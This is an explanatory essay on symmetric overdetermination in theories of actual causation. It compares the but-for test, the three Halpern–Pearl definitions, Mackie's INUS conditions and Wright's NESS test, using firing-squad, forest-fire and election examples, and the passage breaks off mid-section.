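# Symmetric overdetermination: who causes an outcome that several contributors could each have produced alone?

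## What is symmetric overdetermination, and why does it defeat the but-for test?

In symmetric overdetermination, several events each suffice for an outcome, all of them run to completion, and none is a better candidate for its cause than the others. In the usual example, two riflemen fire at a prisoner on their captain's order, both bullets strike at the same moment, and either wound alone would have killed him. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists keep returning to cases like this because the most familiar test of causation has the strange implication that neither rifleman caused the death.

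The puzzle is about actual causation, or what caused a particular event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year. Only the claim about David is about actual causation. People usually make such claims after the fact, and Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, notes that they bear directly on moral responsibility and legal liability.

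Under the but-for test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases (lawsuits over injuries) and traces the idea to David Hume in 1748. To apply the test, we imagine that the event didn't happen, work out how everything else would have responded, and check whether the outcome still occurs. If Suzy throws a rock at a window, the window breaks, and nobody else is around, her throw is a cause because the window would not have broken without it.

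The but-for test goes wrong when two riflemen each fire a fatal shot at the prisoner. Without the first shot, the second still kills him, and without the second, the first does. Neither shot passes the test, although something plainly caused his death. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, works through a version in which Alice and Cynthia both shoot Ben. One might call each shot a cause of his death, or a partial cause, but hardly anyone would say that neither was. The textbook section *11.5 Counterfactual Reasoning* gives this result as one reason for using a firing squad, since each shooter can think that the prisoner would have died anyway. Bavli (2018), in *Counterfactual Causation*, argues that the problem has left legal standards of causation ambiguous and in disarray.

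An election raises the same difficulty with more people. Suppose eleven people vote by simple majority between two candidates, and all eleven back the same one. Had any one of them voted the other way, the candidate would still have won 10–1. Chockler and Halpern point out in *Responsibility and Blame* that, under the simple counterfactual test, the victory therefore has no causes. They find this verdict less troubling than some others, because people do describe the cause of such a victory as somewhat "diffuse". It is still odd that a larger majority should leave the victory with no causes, when each of the six winning votes in a 6–5 win would count as a cause because changing it would have reversed the result.

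In these cases, the but-for test errs by identifying too few causes. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that when the test does identify a contributor as a cause, it is hard to see how it could be wrong, because some change to that contributor would change the outcome.

### Joint necessity, overdetermination and preemption

The but-for test handles some cases with several contributors. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane and Julie poison Bob, and one full dose is deadly. If each gives him half a dose, their acts are jointly necessary. Bob would have lived if either woman had given him nothing, so the test counts both as causes. If each gives him a full dose, his death is overdetermined. He would still have died if only one of them had poisoned him, so the test counts neither as a cause.

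Preemption also involves a backup, but the backup doesn't produce the outcome. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's equally accurate throw would have shattered it if hers hadn't. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test for the same reason a rifleman's shot does, yet almost everyone agrees that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle.

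*Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) treats overdetermination and preemption as two kinds of what the philosopher David Lewis called redundant causation, in which several events occur and each would have caused the outcome without the others. In preemption only one of them actually causes it, while in overdetermination they are causally on a par. If two rocks are thrown, for example, neither arrives first or knocks the other off course. Some philosophers have denied that real events ever fit this description exactly, but the pattern is clear enough to reason about and remains a standard test for new methods. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), for instance, builds its synthetic evaluation around preemption and overdetermination.

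The distinction matters because a change to the but-for test that handles some cases of preemption doesn't help with overdetermination. Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event can cause an outcome through a chain in which each event is a but-for cause of the next, even if the outcome does not depend directly on the first event. Hitchcock applies this to a story in which Billy lets Suzy throw a rock at a window first and would throw only if she did not. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of her rock's flight, and the flight is a but-for cause of the window's breaking. If the rock had vanished in mid-flight, Billy would still have held back because Suzy had thrown, and the window would have survived. Suzy's throw therefore counts as a cause on Lewis's proposal.

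If both rocks instead hit at once, removing Suzy's at any point along its path would not save the window, because Billy's is already on its way. The breaking does not depend on any intermediate event on her side, so adding more steps between her throw and the breaking does not help.

### Structural models

The phrase "everything else responds as it would have" carries a lot of weight in these arguments. Structural models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, make it precise. A model consists of variables, which record what might happen, and equations, which describe how each variable depends on others. Hopkins and Pearl, in *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, give one for the two riflemen. Let C stand for the captain's order, A and B for the two shots, and D for the prisoner's death. Each variable is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.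 One further variable, U, stands for whatever leads the captain to give the order. The equations are:

- C = U
- A = C
- B = C
- D = A ∨ B

The symbol ∨ means "or", so D is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1. Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, not the reverse. For example, if the prisoner dies of a heart attack, that does not make anybody fire.

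U is an exogenous variable, so its value comes from outside the model. The other variables are endogenous, and the equations determine their values. A context is a choice of values for the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable. With U = 1, the captain gives the order (C = 1), both riflemen fire (A = 1 and B = 1), and the prisoner dies (D = 1 ∨ 1 = 1).

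To find what would have happened without the first shot, we perform an intervention, which replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Solving again in the same context gives C = 1, A = 0, B = 1, and D = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so the prisoner still dies. The prisoner also dies if we set B to 0 instead.

Setting A to 0 stops the first rifleman from firing but changes only what lies downstream of A. The captain's order therefore still stands, the second rifleman still fires, and the prisoner still dies. The intervention doesn't let us infer from the first rifleman's silence that there was no order and that the second would also have held his fire. Setting C to 0, however, makes A, B and D all 0, so the captain's order is a but-for cause of the death although neither shot is.

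In these terms, an event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both actually occur and setting X to some other value x′ would prevent the outcome. The result can therefore depend on which other values the model allows. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a deadly dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, her act passes the test, since Bob would then have received only half a dose and lived. Dyrkolbotn observes that if the model allows Julie only a half or a whole dose, her act fails too, because half from each woman still adds up to a deadly dose. Neither woman's act is then a but-for cause of Bob's death, although what they actually did has not changed.

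Changing one symbol turns overdetermination into joint necessity. If the prisoner dies only when both bullets hit, the last equation becomes D = A ∧ B, where ∧ means "and". Setting either A or B to 0 now gives D = 0, so each shot is a but-for cause. Halpern makes the same contrast with a forest fire. In one version the fire needs both lightning and an arsonist's match, and in the other either is enough.

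Modelling preemption requires extra variables. If a model of the bottle example includes only the two throws and the shattering, its equation for the shattering is "Suzy throws or Billy throws". This has the same form as the riflemen's equation and doesn't distinguish Suzy from Billy, so a modeller who stops there will mistake preemption for overdetermination. Halpern adds a variable for each rock's hitting the bottle, with Billy's rock hitting only if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. The equations then include the asymmetry between the two throws.

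Halpern argues that explaining causation with a causal model is not circular, because the equations describe the effects of interventions, not which event actually caused which. In the riflemen example, two people can accept every equation in the model, agree on what would happen under every intervention, and still disagree about whether the first shot caused the death.

"Firing squad" refers to two different examples in this literature. In Hopkins and Pearl's example, both rifles are live. In Chockler and Halpern's, which they credit to Tim Williamson, only one of ten marksmen has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The prisoner would have survived without that marksman's shot, so the death is not overdetermined. They use the example to separate responsibility from blame.

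### The vote as a threshold model

Halpern represents the election with twelve variables, one for each ballot and one for the result. Here X₁ to X₁₁ stand for the ballots, with 1 for a vote for the winner and 0 for a vote for the opponent. W stands for the victory, and equals 1 if X₁ + … + X₁₁ ≥ 6 and 0 otherwise.

This is a threshold model, in which the outcome occurs if at least t contributors act. Let m be the number who actually do. In the 11–0 vote, t = 6 and m = 11, so W = 1. Intervening to set X₁ = 0 lowers the sum of the ballots to 10, and W is still 1. The same holds for each of the other ballots.

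The same arithmetic applies whenever m people contribute to an outcome that requires t of them. Removing one contributor leaves m − 1, so the outcome fails only if m − 1 is less than t. Since the outcome occurred, this happens exactly when m = t. Each contributor is then a but-for cause, but if there are more contributors than needed, none of them is. Preventing the outcome requires removing at least m − t + 1 contributors, which is one for a 6–5 vote, three for an 8–3 vote, and six for an 11–0 vote.

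The shootings and poisonings fit the same scheme. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) note in *What caused what?* that "and" and "or" are threshold rules. With two contributors, "and" has a threshold of two and "or" has a threshold of one.

| Case | t | m | Is each contributor necessary? | Is one contributor sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two half doses of poison | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
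| 6–5 vote | 6 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Two live rifles | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 11–0 vote | 6 | 11 | No | No |

The 11–0 vote differs from the shooting in more than the number of people involved. Each rifleman's bullet was enough to kill, but no single ballot was enough to decide the vote, because one ballot against ten loses. Albantakis and colleagues still treat the vote as overdetermination, while noting that no single ballot is necessary or sufficient. It would not qualify under the definition that Schaffer takes from Lewis, which requires each event to be capable of causing the outcome without the others.

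In the election, any six ballots are enough to elect the candidate. There are 462 such groups of six, and each voter belongs to 252 of them. Any two groups share at least one voter, because two separate groups would need twelve voters and there are only eleven. The election therefore has no pair of independent sufficient causes, whereas the two rifles are such a pair. The candidate received five more ballots than needed, but because the ballots are interchangeable, no particular five can be identified as the extra ones.

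Because of this difference, an argument about one case may not apply to the other. If a rifleman counts as a cause because his shot was enough by itself, a voter cannot count as a cause for the same reason. The voter would have to count as one because she belonged to a group that was enough.

In both cases, though, the outcome depends on the contributors taken together. Setting A and B to 0 at once gives D = 0, and moving any six of the eleven ballots to the opponent makes the opponent win. The but-for test misses this dependence because it changes only one event at a time.

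## Is each shooter or voter a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definitions?

In the but-for test, we change one event and let everything else respond. The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation extend this test by letting us hold other variables in place and test several events together. The three versions of the definition differ on symmetric overdetermination. Under the original and updated versions, each rifleman's shot is a cause of the prisoner's death and each ballot is a cause of an 11–0 victory, but under the modified version, each is only part of a cause.

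Halpern and Pearl introduced the original definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2001). They updated it in the 2005 journal version after Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Halpern and Pass describe the Halpern–Pearl definition as perhaps the most prominent current one.

### The three conditions

Let X stand for one or more variables, x for their actual values, and φ for the outcome. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

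- AC1 (actuality): X = x and φ both actually occur.
- AC2 (dependence): φ depends on X = x, perhaps only while some other variables are held at particular values.
- AC3 (minimality): no smaller set of the events in X = x meets AC1 and AC2.

The minimality condition, AC3, removes irrelevant events from a proposed cause. Halpern and Pearl point out that if dropping a match causes a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also pass the tests of actuality and dependence, but AC3 excludes the sneeze. When X contains two or more variables, the cause is conjunctive, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause.

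The definitions differ only in AC2. Write [X ← x′]φ for "φ would occur if we set X to x′", and ¬φ for "φ does not occur". In the original definition, we divide the endogenous variables into two groups, W and Z, with X in Z, and look for values x′ and w′ that satisfy two clauses:

- (a) [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ. With W set to w′, changing X prevents the outcome.
- (b) [X ← x, W ← w′]φ. With W still at w′, putting X back restores the outcome, and it does so even if we also reset any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.

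Clause (a) is the but-for test, except that the variables in W may be set to values they never had. By itself, it would count some non-causes as causes. In the bottle example, Suzy's rock arrives first, but if she hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw, so his throw passes clause (a). It fails clause (b) because his rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we remove Suzy's throw, keep Billy's, and reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives.

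The updated definition strengthens clause (b) by requiring that the outcome also occur when only some of the variables in W take their hypothetical values and the rest keep their actual ones. The change responds to a counterexample in which one person loads a gun for a second, who never fires it, while a third loads and fires his own gun and kills the prisoner. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because we may suppose that the second person fired and the third did not. Under the updated definition, we must also consider the case where neither of them fires. The prisoner then lives even though the first gun is loaded, so loading it is not a cause.

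The modified definition replaces all of this with one clause:

- [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where w gives the actual values of the variables in W.

This definition replaces w′ with w, so we can hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Clause (b) is then unnecessary, because setting X back to x returns us to what actually happened. In the bottle example, if we hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Holding variables fixed in this way cannot make the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

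Halpern and Pearl had already considered this restriction in 2005. They attributed it to Hitchcock and noted that clause (b) would then hold automatically. They rejected it because they thought some genuine causes can be identified only when other variables take values they did not actually have. Their example was an overdetermined forest fire.

### The forest fire

Lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. In Halpern's model, L = 1 if lightning strikes, MD = 1 if the arsonist drops the match, and FF = 1 if there is a forest fire. The context sets both L and MD to 1. Suppose first that either one alone is enough to start a fire, so FF = L ∨ MD.

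Under the original and updated definitions, the lightning is a cause by itself:

1. L = 1 and FF = 1, so AC1 holds.
2. Put MD in W and set it to 0, contrary to fact. If L = 0 as well, FF = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, so clause (a) holds.
3. Return L to 1 and leave MD at 0. Now FF = 1 ∨ 0 = 1. If MD goes back to 1, as the updated definition also requires us to check, FF = 1 ∨ 1 = 1. Clause (b) holds.
4. L is a single variable, so there is nothing to remove and AC3 holds.

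The same steps with the letters exchanged make the match a cause too.

The second step is not available under the modified definition, because MD was not actually 0:

1. Set L to 0. We can leave MD alone or freeze it at 1, and either way FF = 0 ∨ 1 = 1. The lightning fails AC2.
2. Set MD to 0. L stays at 1 and FF = 1 ∨ 0 = 1. The match fails AC2.
3. Set L and MD to 0 together. Now FF = 0, so the pair passes AC2.
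4. Neither member passes without the other, so the pair passes AC3.

The cause is therefore L = 1 ∧ MD = 1. The lightning and the match are each part of this cause, but neither is a cause on its own.

Now suppose the fire needs both, so that FF = L ∧ MD. Setting either variable to 0 gives FF = 0, so the lightning and the match are each but-for causes. Halpern proves that a single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three definitions. Under the modified definition, the pair is not a cause here, because each event is already a cause on its own.

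When either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the modified definition gives one conjunctive cause, "the lightning and the match", even though the fire did not need both. This is because AC2 depends on what we would have to change to prevent the fire, and here we would have to change both events. When both are necessary, changing either one would prevent the fire, so each is a separate cause.

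In *Actual Causality*, a set of survey slides, Halpern suggests that we can sometimes think of the conjunction as a disjunction. "There was lightning or a match" is a but-for cause of the fire, since there would have been no fire if that statement had been false. Halpern and Pearl considered disjunctive causes for the same kind of case in 2005 but decided against them, reasoning that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused the fire" can only sensibly mean that A caused it or that B did. That is a fair reading of the English sentence, but it doesn't fit the modified definition, under which the fire depends on the disjunction and on neither event by itself.

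The same 2005 paper has an early example of a joint verdict. Halpern and Pearl define a strong cause as one that would still have produced the outcome however the variables in W were set. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match, either of which is enough to burn the forest, and each could also have called the fire department, which would have saved the forest whatever the other did. With this option, neither match is a strong cause by itself, because the other arsonist might have called, but the two matches together are. Halpern and Pearl found it strange that a phone call nobody made should have this effect, and concluded that the definition of strong causation is too strict. Under the modified definition, the joint verdict follows from the equation FF = L ∨ MD without any such option.

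With three variables, we can find every cause by hand. For larger models, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give the first method guaranteed to list all actual causes of an outcome under the modified definition and nothing else. In their forest-fire example, the fire has one joint cause when either event is enough to start it and two single causes when both are needed. They ran the method on random models with up to 15 variables. In the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that can influence the outcome; for eleven ballots, 3¹¹ is about 177,000.

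### Counting the causes of an election victory

In the eleven-person election, six votes are enough to win. If the result is 11–0, the original and updated definitions allow us to test one voter's ballot by supposing that five of the other voters backed the opponent. The vote is then 6–5, and changing the chosen voter's ballot reverses the result. If that ballot stays as it was, the candidate still wins, by 6–5 or by more if some of the five return to their actual votes, so clause (b) also holds. Each of the eleven ballots is therefore a cause by itself. In general, when m people vote for the winner, the same argument works for each of them if we switch m − 6 of the others to the opponent.

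Halpern showed with a two-voter example in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that the updated definition produces conjunctive causes in some models. He also proved that it never does when nothing outside the proposed cause influences the events in it. Ballots that depend only on the context meet this condition, as do the lightning and the match.

Under the modified definition, we cannot suppose that anyone else voted differently, and freezing the other ballots makes no difference because they would have stayed the same anyway. We can only enlarge the set of ballots we change. If the winner received m votes and needed t, reversing the result requires changing at least m − t + 1 of them. A cause must be minimal, so every cause contains exactly m − t + 1 votes. Votes for the loser are never part of a cause, since switching them would only add to the winner's total.

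Any m − t + 1 of the m winning votes will do. The number of causes is therefore the number of ways to choose m − t + 1 things from m. For t = 6 this gives:

| Result | Votes in each cause | Number of causes | Causes that include a given winning vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 2 | 21 | 6 |
| 8–3 | 3 | 56 | 21 |
| 9–2 | 4 | 126 | 56 |
| 10–1 | 5 | 252 | 126 |
| 11–0 | 6 | 462 | 252 |

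In a 6–5 vote, each winning ballot is a but-for cause and so counts as a cause under all the definitions. At 7–4, no single ballot is a cause, and the victory has 21 causes, each a pair of winning ballots. As the majority grows, the causes become larger and more numerous, but every winning ballot still belongs to some of them.

Each cause contains m − t + 1 votes because setting that many aside leaves the winner with t − 1, one too few, and any single member of the cause would supply the missing vote. In the 8–3 election, for example, setting aside any three of the winning voters leaves five, who need just one of the three to elect the candidate. "At least one of these three voted for the winner" is therefore a but-for cause, as in Halpern's disjunctive reading.

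At 11–0, the causes happen to be the same 462 groups of six that were each enough to elect the candidate, because the size of a cause, m − t + 1, equals the threshold t only when m = 2t − 1. At 8–3, the causes are 56 groups of three, while the smallest groups that can elect the candidate are 28 groups of six. The NESS test, which looks for necessary elements of sufficient sets, therefore starts from different groups of voters than the Halpern–Pearl causes.

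The shootings are the other extreme. If one bullet is enough to kill, t = 1, so each cause has m − 1 + 1 = m members, and there is only one such set. The two riflemen therefore form a single conjunctive cause. If ten people fired live rounds at once, there would again be one cause, with ten members.

Adding details of how votes are counted to the model need not change these verdicts. Halpern considers two people who both vote for a measure that needs only one vote, with a machine that adds up the votes. The measure passes if the total is at least 1, and the actual total is 2. Freezing the total at 2 does not make either vote a cause, because the voters can then no longer affect the result. The two votes remain a conjunctive cause. The machine is a problem for an account that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, under which nothing on the path from cause to outcome may change value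 when we alter variables off the path. To show that the first vote matters, we would have to remove the second, but this changes the total from 2 to 1, which the account forbids, so neither vote counts as a cause. Some other additions, such as a variable recording which mechanism started the fire, do turn a part of a cause into a cause.

### A captain and two riflemen

The firing squad combines a but-for cause with an overdetermined one. Pearl's *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* gives a version in which U is a court's order, which the captain passes on to the two riflemen with a signal. The equations are the same as before.

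The captain's signal is a but-for cause of the death and hence a cause under every version of the definition. Each shot is also a cause under the original and updated definitions, which let us suppose that the other rifleman held his fire. Under the modified definition, we have to change both shots, because the prisoner still dies if we change only one. With A = 0 and B = 0, he lives even though the captain has signalled, so the two shots together form a conjunctive cause.

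Under the modified definition, the captain has a fuller causal role than the riflemen, even though they fired the bullets, because both shots depended on his signal. Who was closest to the death doesn't matter. If two officers had signalled independently, and either signal had been enough to make both riflemen fire, the two signals together would have been a conjunctive cause too.

The captain's signal also shows why it matters that freezing is optional. The signal reaches the prisoner along two paths, one through each rifleman. Hitchcock proposed in 2001 that an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it along a single path, with everything off that path frozen at its actual value. To test the path through A, we freeze B at 1, and the prisoner dies whatever the captain does. The path through B gives the same result, so the signal would not be a cause, although it passes the but-for test.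 Halpern raises this objection to Hitchcock's proposal, using the same structure with different variable names. The modified definition avoids the problem because it allows us to freeze nothing.

### Every part of a cause is a cause under the earlier definitions

In the fire, the vote and the shooting, an event is part of a cause under the modified definition if and only if it is a cause under the original and updated definitions. One direction holds in general, by Halpern's Theorem 2.3. If X = x is part of a cause of φ under the modified definition, then it is a cause of φ under both earlier definitions.

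Suppose that X₁, …, Xₙ together form a cause under the modified definition. Then changing them all to some alternative values, with certain other variables frozen, prevents the outcome. To prove that X₁ is a cause by itself under the original definition, we use a hypothetical situation in which W contains X₂, …, Xₙ at their alternative values, along with the frozen variables.

- Changing X₁ as well now prevents the outcome, because every member of the cause has changed. Clause (a) holds.
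- Put X₁ back at its actual value and leave the others changed. The outcome must occur. If it did not, then X₂, …, Xₙ would have been enough to prevent it with X₁ frozen, and the set we began with would not have been minimal. The same argument applies if we reset further variables to their actual values, since we could have frozen those too. Clause (b) holds.
- For the updated definition, we must also consider changing only some of X₂, …, Xₙ. If that prevented the outcome, an even smaller set would pass the modified test, which minimality again rules out. If we change none of them, everything is as it actually was and the outcome occurs.

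When n = 1 there are no other members to move, and the result is immediate.

In the fire example, this construction gives the situation in which the arsonist drops no match. In the 11–0 vote, it moves the other five votes of a six-vote cause to the opponent, which leaves a 6–5 election. These are the situations we had to imagine earlier for the lightning and the single ballot to count as causes. Minimality in the modified definition serves the same purpose as clause (b) in the older ones.

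The converse is false, because an event can be a cause under the earlier definitions without being even part of one under the modified definition. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms were enough to kill them, the two companies form a conjunctive cause, as the riflemen do. If 80 were needed, A is a but-for cause, since B's 60 kilograms would not have killed the fish. B is then not part of any cause under the modified definition. Its pollution makes no difference while A's stays at 100, and a set containing both companies is not minimal because A is a cause by itself. Under the earlier definitions, B is still a cause if A could have dumped, for example, 50 kilograms, because the fish would then have survived without B's 60.

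Suppose the captain of the firing squad also fires whenever he gives the signal, and the model uses one variable, C, for both acts, so that D = C ∨ A ∨ B. Setting C to 0 still stops everybody, so the captain remains a but-for cause. Setting A and B to 0 no longer saves the prisoner, because the captain shoots him. Adding C to the set does save him, but C was enough by itself, so the larger set fails AC3. The riflemen are therefore neither causes nor parts of causes, although each put a fatal bullet into the prisoner. Rosenberg and Glymour raised a similar case in 2018, about a gang leader who joins his gang in a killing, and Beckers discusses it in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021). Giving the captain's shot its own variable makes the three shots a conjunctive cause again, but it is hard to believe that the riflemen's causal role depends on that choice.

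### Is being part of a cause enough?

People ordinarily say that each of two arsonists caused the fire. In his slides, Halpern concedes that the modified definition's verdict "seems inconsistent with natural language usage". Besides the disjunctive reading, he gives the simpler reply that what we call a cause in everyday speech is usually part of a cause in the technical sense. On this view, the two riflemen and the eleven voters are all causes in the everyday sense, and the dispute is about how to use the word "cause". Halpern uses the terms loosely himself, calling each voter in an 11–0 election "(part of) a cause" on one slide and a voter's ballot simply a cause on the next.

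With this translation, the modified and updated definitions agree on nearly all the examples in Halpern's 2015 paper. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* lists only three exceptions: the two polluters, a lamp with three switches, and an election with a third candidate.

Halpern sees merit in both ways of describing the fire. The earlier definitions arguably have the advantage of making the lightning and the match causes without qualification. But they give the same list of causes whether the fire needed both events or only one. The modified definition distinguishes the two cases. In a threshold model, we can even use it to work out the threshold. If eight voters belong to causes and each cause has three members, the threshold must be 8 − 3 + 1 = 6.

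The modified definition is also simpler to state and apply. Checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, but under the original it is complete for a class that is higher in the polynomial hierarchy and that computer scientists believe to be harder.

Another advantage Halpern claims for the modified definition is more doubtful if we treat parts of causes as causes. An assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. Under the original and updated definitions it did, because the victim's survival would have depended on it if the assassin had used the poison. Under the modified definition the antidote is not a cause, but it is part of one, together with the assassin's restraint, because the victim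 would have died if there had been poison and no antidote.

The equation "the victim survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard adds the antidote" has the same form as FF = L ∨ MD. So if being part of a cause is enough to make the match a cause of the fire, it is also enough to make the antidote a cause of the survival. No definition based only on the equations and the actual values can separate the two cases.

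Halpern replies that calling the antidote part of a cause is not so unreasonable, and that intuitions may differ. For those who disagree, he adds a ranking of situations by normality, developed with Hitchcock. The antidote matters only in a situation where the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing, and we may disregard that situation because it is not at least as normal as what actually happened. A forest with no lightning and no arsonist is perfectly normal, so the match still counts as part of a cause. But the ranking can be added to any of the three definitions, so if we read "part of a cause" as "cause", the ranking, not the modified definition, excludes the antidote.

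## Do accounts based on sufficiency reach the same verdict?

The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definitions identify causes by what would have prevented the outcome. An older approach starts from what was enough to produce it. Each rifleman's bullet was enough to kill the prisoner, so each shot is a cause under the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985. But the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who used nearly the same concepts, concluded that overdetermining events are a cause only in combination. Schaffer calls Mackie's view collectivism and the view that each event is a cause individualism.

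### Mackie's minimal sufficient conditions

A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if, against a given background, the outcome always follows when they all hold. The set is minimal if it would not be sufficient without any one of its members. In a 10–1 vote where six votes win, any six of the ten winning ballots form a minimal sufficient condition, because six guarantee victory however everyone else votes and five do not.

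Mackie built his best-known idea, the INUS condition, from such sets. The course handout *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004) defines it as an Insufficient but Necessary part of a condition that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient. Each winning ballot is an INUS condition. One ballot can't elect anybody, but in any group of exactly six winning ballots, all six are necessary for the group to be sufficient. No such group was itself necessary, because another six would have been enough. A rifleman's shot is not an INUS condition, since it was sufficient by itself. Mackie therefore required a cause to be "at least" an INUS condition, which also includes conditions that are sufficient on their own.

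If meeting this requirement were enough, every shooter and every winning voter would be a cause. But Schaffer explains that Mackie's 1965 account also required a cause to be non-redundant, meaning that no minimal sufficient condition occurred without it. The first rifleman's shot is redundant because the second shot was a minimal sufficient condition by itself. Each winning ballot in the 10–1 vote is redundant too, because the other nine contain 84 groups of six, each a minimal sufficient condition. In a 6–5 vote there is only one winning group of six, so none of its ballots is redundant.

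For shootings and votes like these, the non-redundancy requirement is equivalent to the but-for test. An event belongs to every minimal sufficient condition that occurred if and only if the other events would not have been enough to produce the outcome without it.

Mackie's 1974 book, *The Cement of the Universe*, reaches the same result more directly. *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination* (Ennis 2022) quotes its formula that a cause is "both necessary in the circumstances for and causally prior to" its effect. Neither overdetermining event is necessary. According to the course notes *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie accepted that neither event is a cause, though their combination is. The notes leave open, as a homework problem, whether a combination of two events is itself an event.

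It is also unclear what it means for the combination not to occur. If one rifleman holds his fire, the two shots have not both occurred, but the prisoner still dies. The combination is necessary for his death only if its absence means that neither man fired. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition treats conjunctive causes this way, changing all their members at once.

Collectivism looks most natural in an example of Mackie's that Schaffer quotes. A sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, although a lighter blow or a hammer head with part missing would have been enough. We readily say that the blow flattened the chestnut, and feel no need to ask which parts of the head were responsible. Two riflemen's shots are harder to treat as a single blow, since each man could have held his fire independently.

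### Wright's NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, quotes Wright's 2011 statement of the test, in which a cause is "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". Beckers then translates it into structural models. When an outcome depends directly on C, C is a NESS cause if it occurred and we can find a set W of other actual events such that:

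- C and W together guarantee the outcome, whatever values the remaining variables take.
- W alone does not guarantee it.

For the first rifleman, W can be empty. His shot guarantees the prisoner's death whether or not the second rifleman fires, and if neither shot is specified, the death is not guaranteed. His shot is therefore a NESS cause, and so is the second rifleman's.

For a winning voter in the 10–1 election, let W be any five of the other nine winning ballots. Adding her vote makes six, so the candidate wins even if the other five people all back the opponent. Without it, the candidate could lose. NESS requires only one such set, and there are 126 ways to choose W, so each of the ten winning ballots is a NESS cause. The one vote for the opponent isn't, because adding it to a set of ballots never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

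If a cause works through intermediate steps, we apply the test to each step and look for a chain of NESS causes leading to the outcome. The captain's order is a NESS cause of each shot, and each shot is a NESS cause of the death, so the order is a NESS cause of the death.

Mackie and Wright disagree about overdetermination because Mackie required a cause to belong to every minimal sufficient set that occurred, while Wright requires it to belong to at least one. In the 10–1 vote, each winning voter belongs to 126 of the 210 minimal sufficient sets, which meets Wright's requirement but not Mackie's. Wright calls his requirement weak necessity and contrasts it with the strong necessity of the but-for test.

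Both accounts need to limit what can go into a sufficient set. Suppose a bystander sneezes as the first rifleman fires. The statements "the bystander sneezed" and "either the bystander did not sneeze or the rifleman fired" together imply that the rifleman fired, and hence that the prisoner died, but neither implies his death on its own. The sneeze then seems to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. The course notes raise a general version of this objection to Mackie, and suggest that the only way to avoid it is to disallow "either–or" conditions.

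Wright avoids such tricks by distinguishing logical sufficiency from causal sufficiency, which requires the outcome to follow through causal laws. Beckers argues that structural equations can serve as these laws. The equation for the prisoner's death includes only the two shots, so adding the sneeze to a set never helps guarantee the death.

### Counting winning groups and blocking groups

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition also identifies groups of voters as causes, but usually different groups. In the 10–1 vote, its causes are the smallest groups that could have prevented the victory by voting the other way. These groups have five members, whereas the minimal sufficient sets have six, because five votes are not enough to win.

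| Case | Smallest groups that guarantee the outcome | Smallest groups whose absence would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Two half doses of poison | 1 group of 2 | 2 groups of 1 |
| Two live rifles | 2 groups of 1 | 1 group of 2 |
| 6–5 vote | 1 group of 6 | 6 groups of 1 |
| 8–3 vote | 28 groups of 6 | 56 groups of 3 |
| 10–1 vote | 210 groups of 6 | 252 groups of 5 |
| 11–0 vote | 462 groups of 6 | 462 groups of 6 |

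Each half dose is necessary for the outcome but not sufficient, while each rifle shot is sufficient but not necessary. The 11–0 vote, the standard example in this literature, doesn't show this difference between necessity and sufficiency because each vote is neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Why both approaches pick out the same people

The groups differ, but the same people belong to them in all these cases. This holds for any model in which each contributor either acts or does not, the outcome depends directly on who acts, and an extra contributor never undoes the outcome.

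A set of people who acted is sufficient if they would have produced the outcome with everyone else absent, and blocking if the outcome would have failed had they all stayed out. A contributor belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when they belong to some minimal blocking set.

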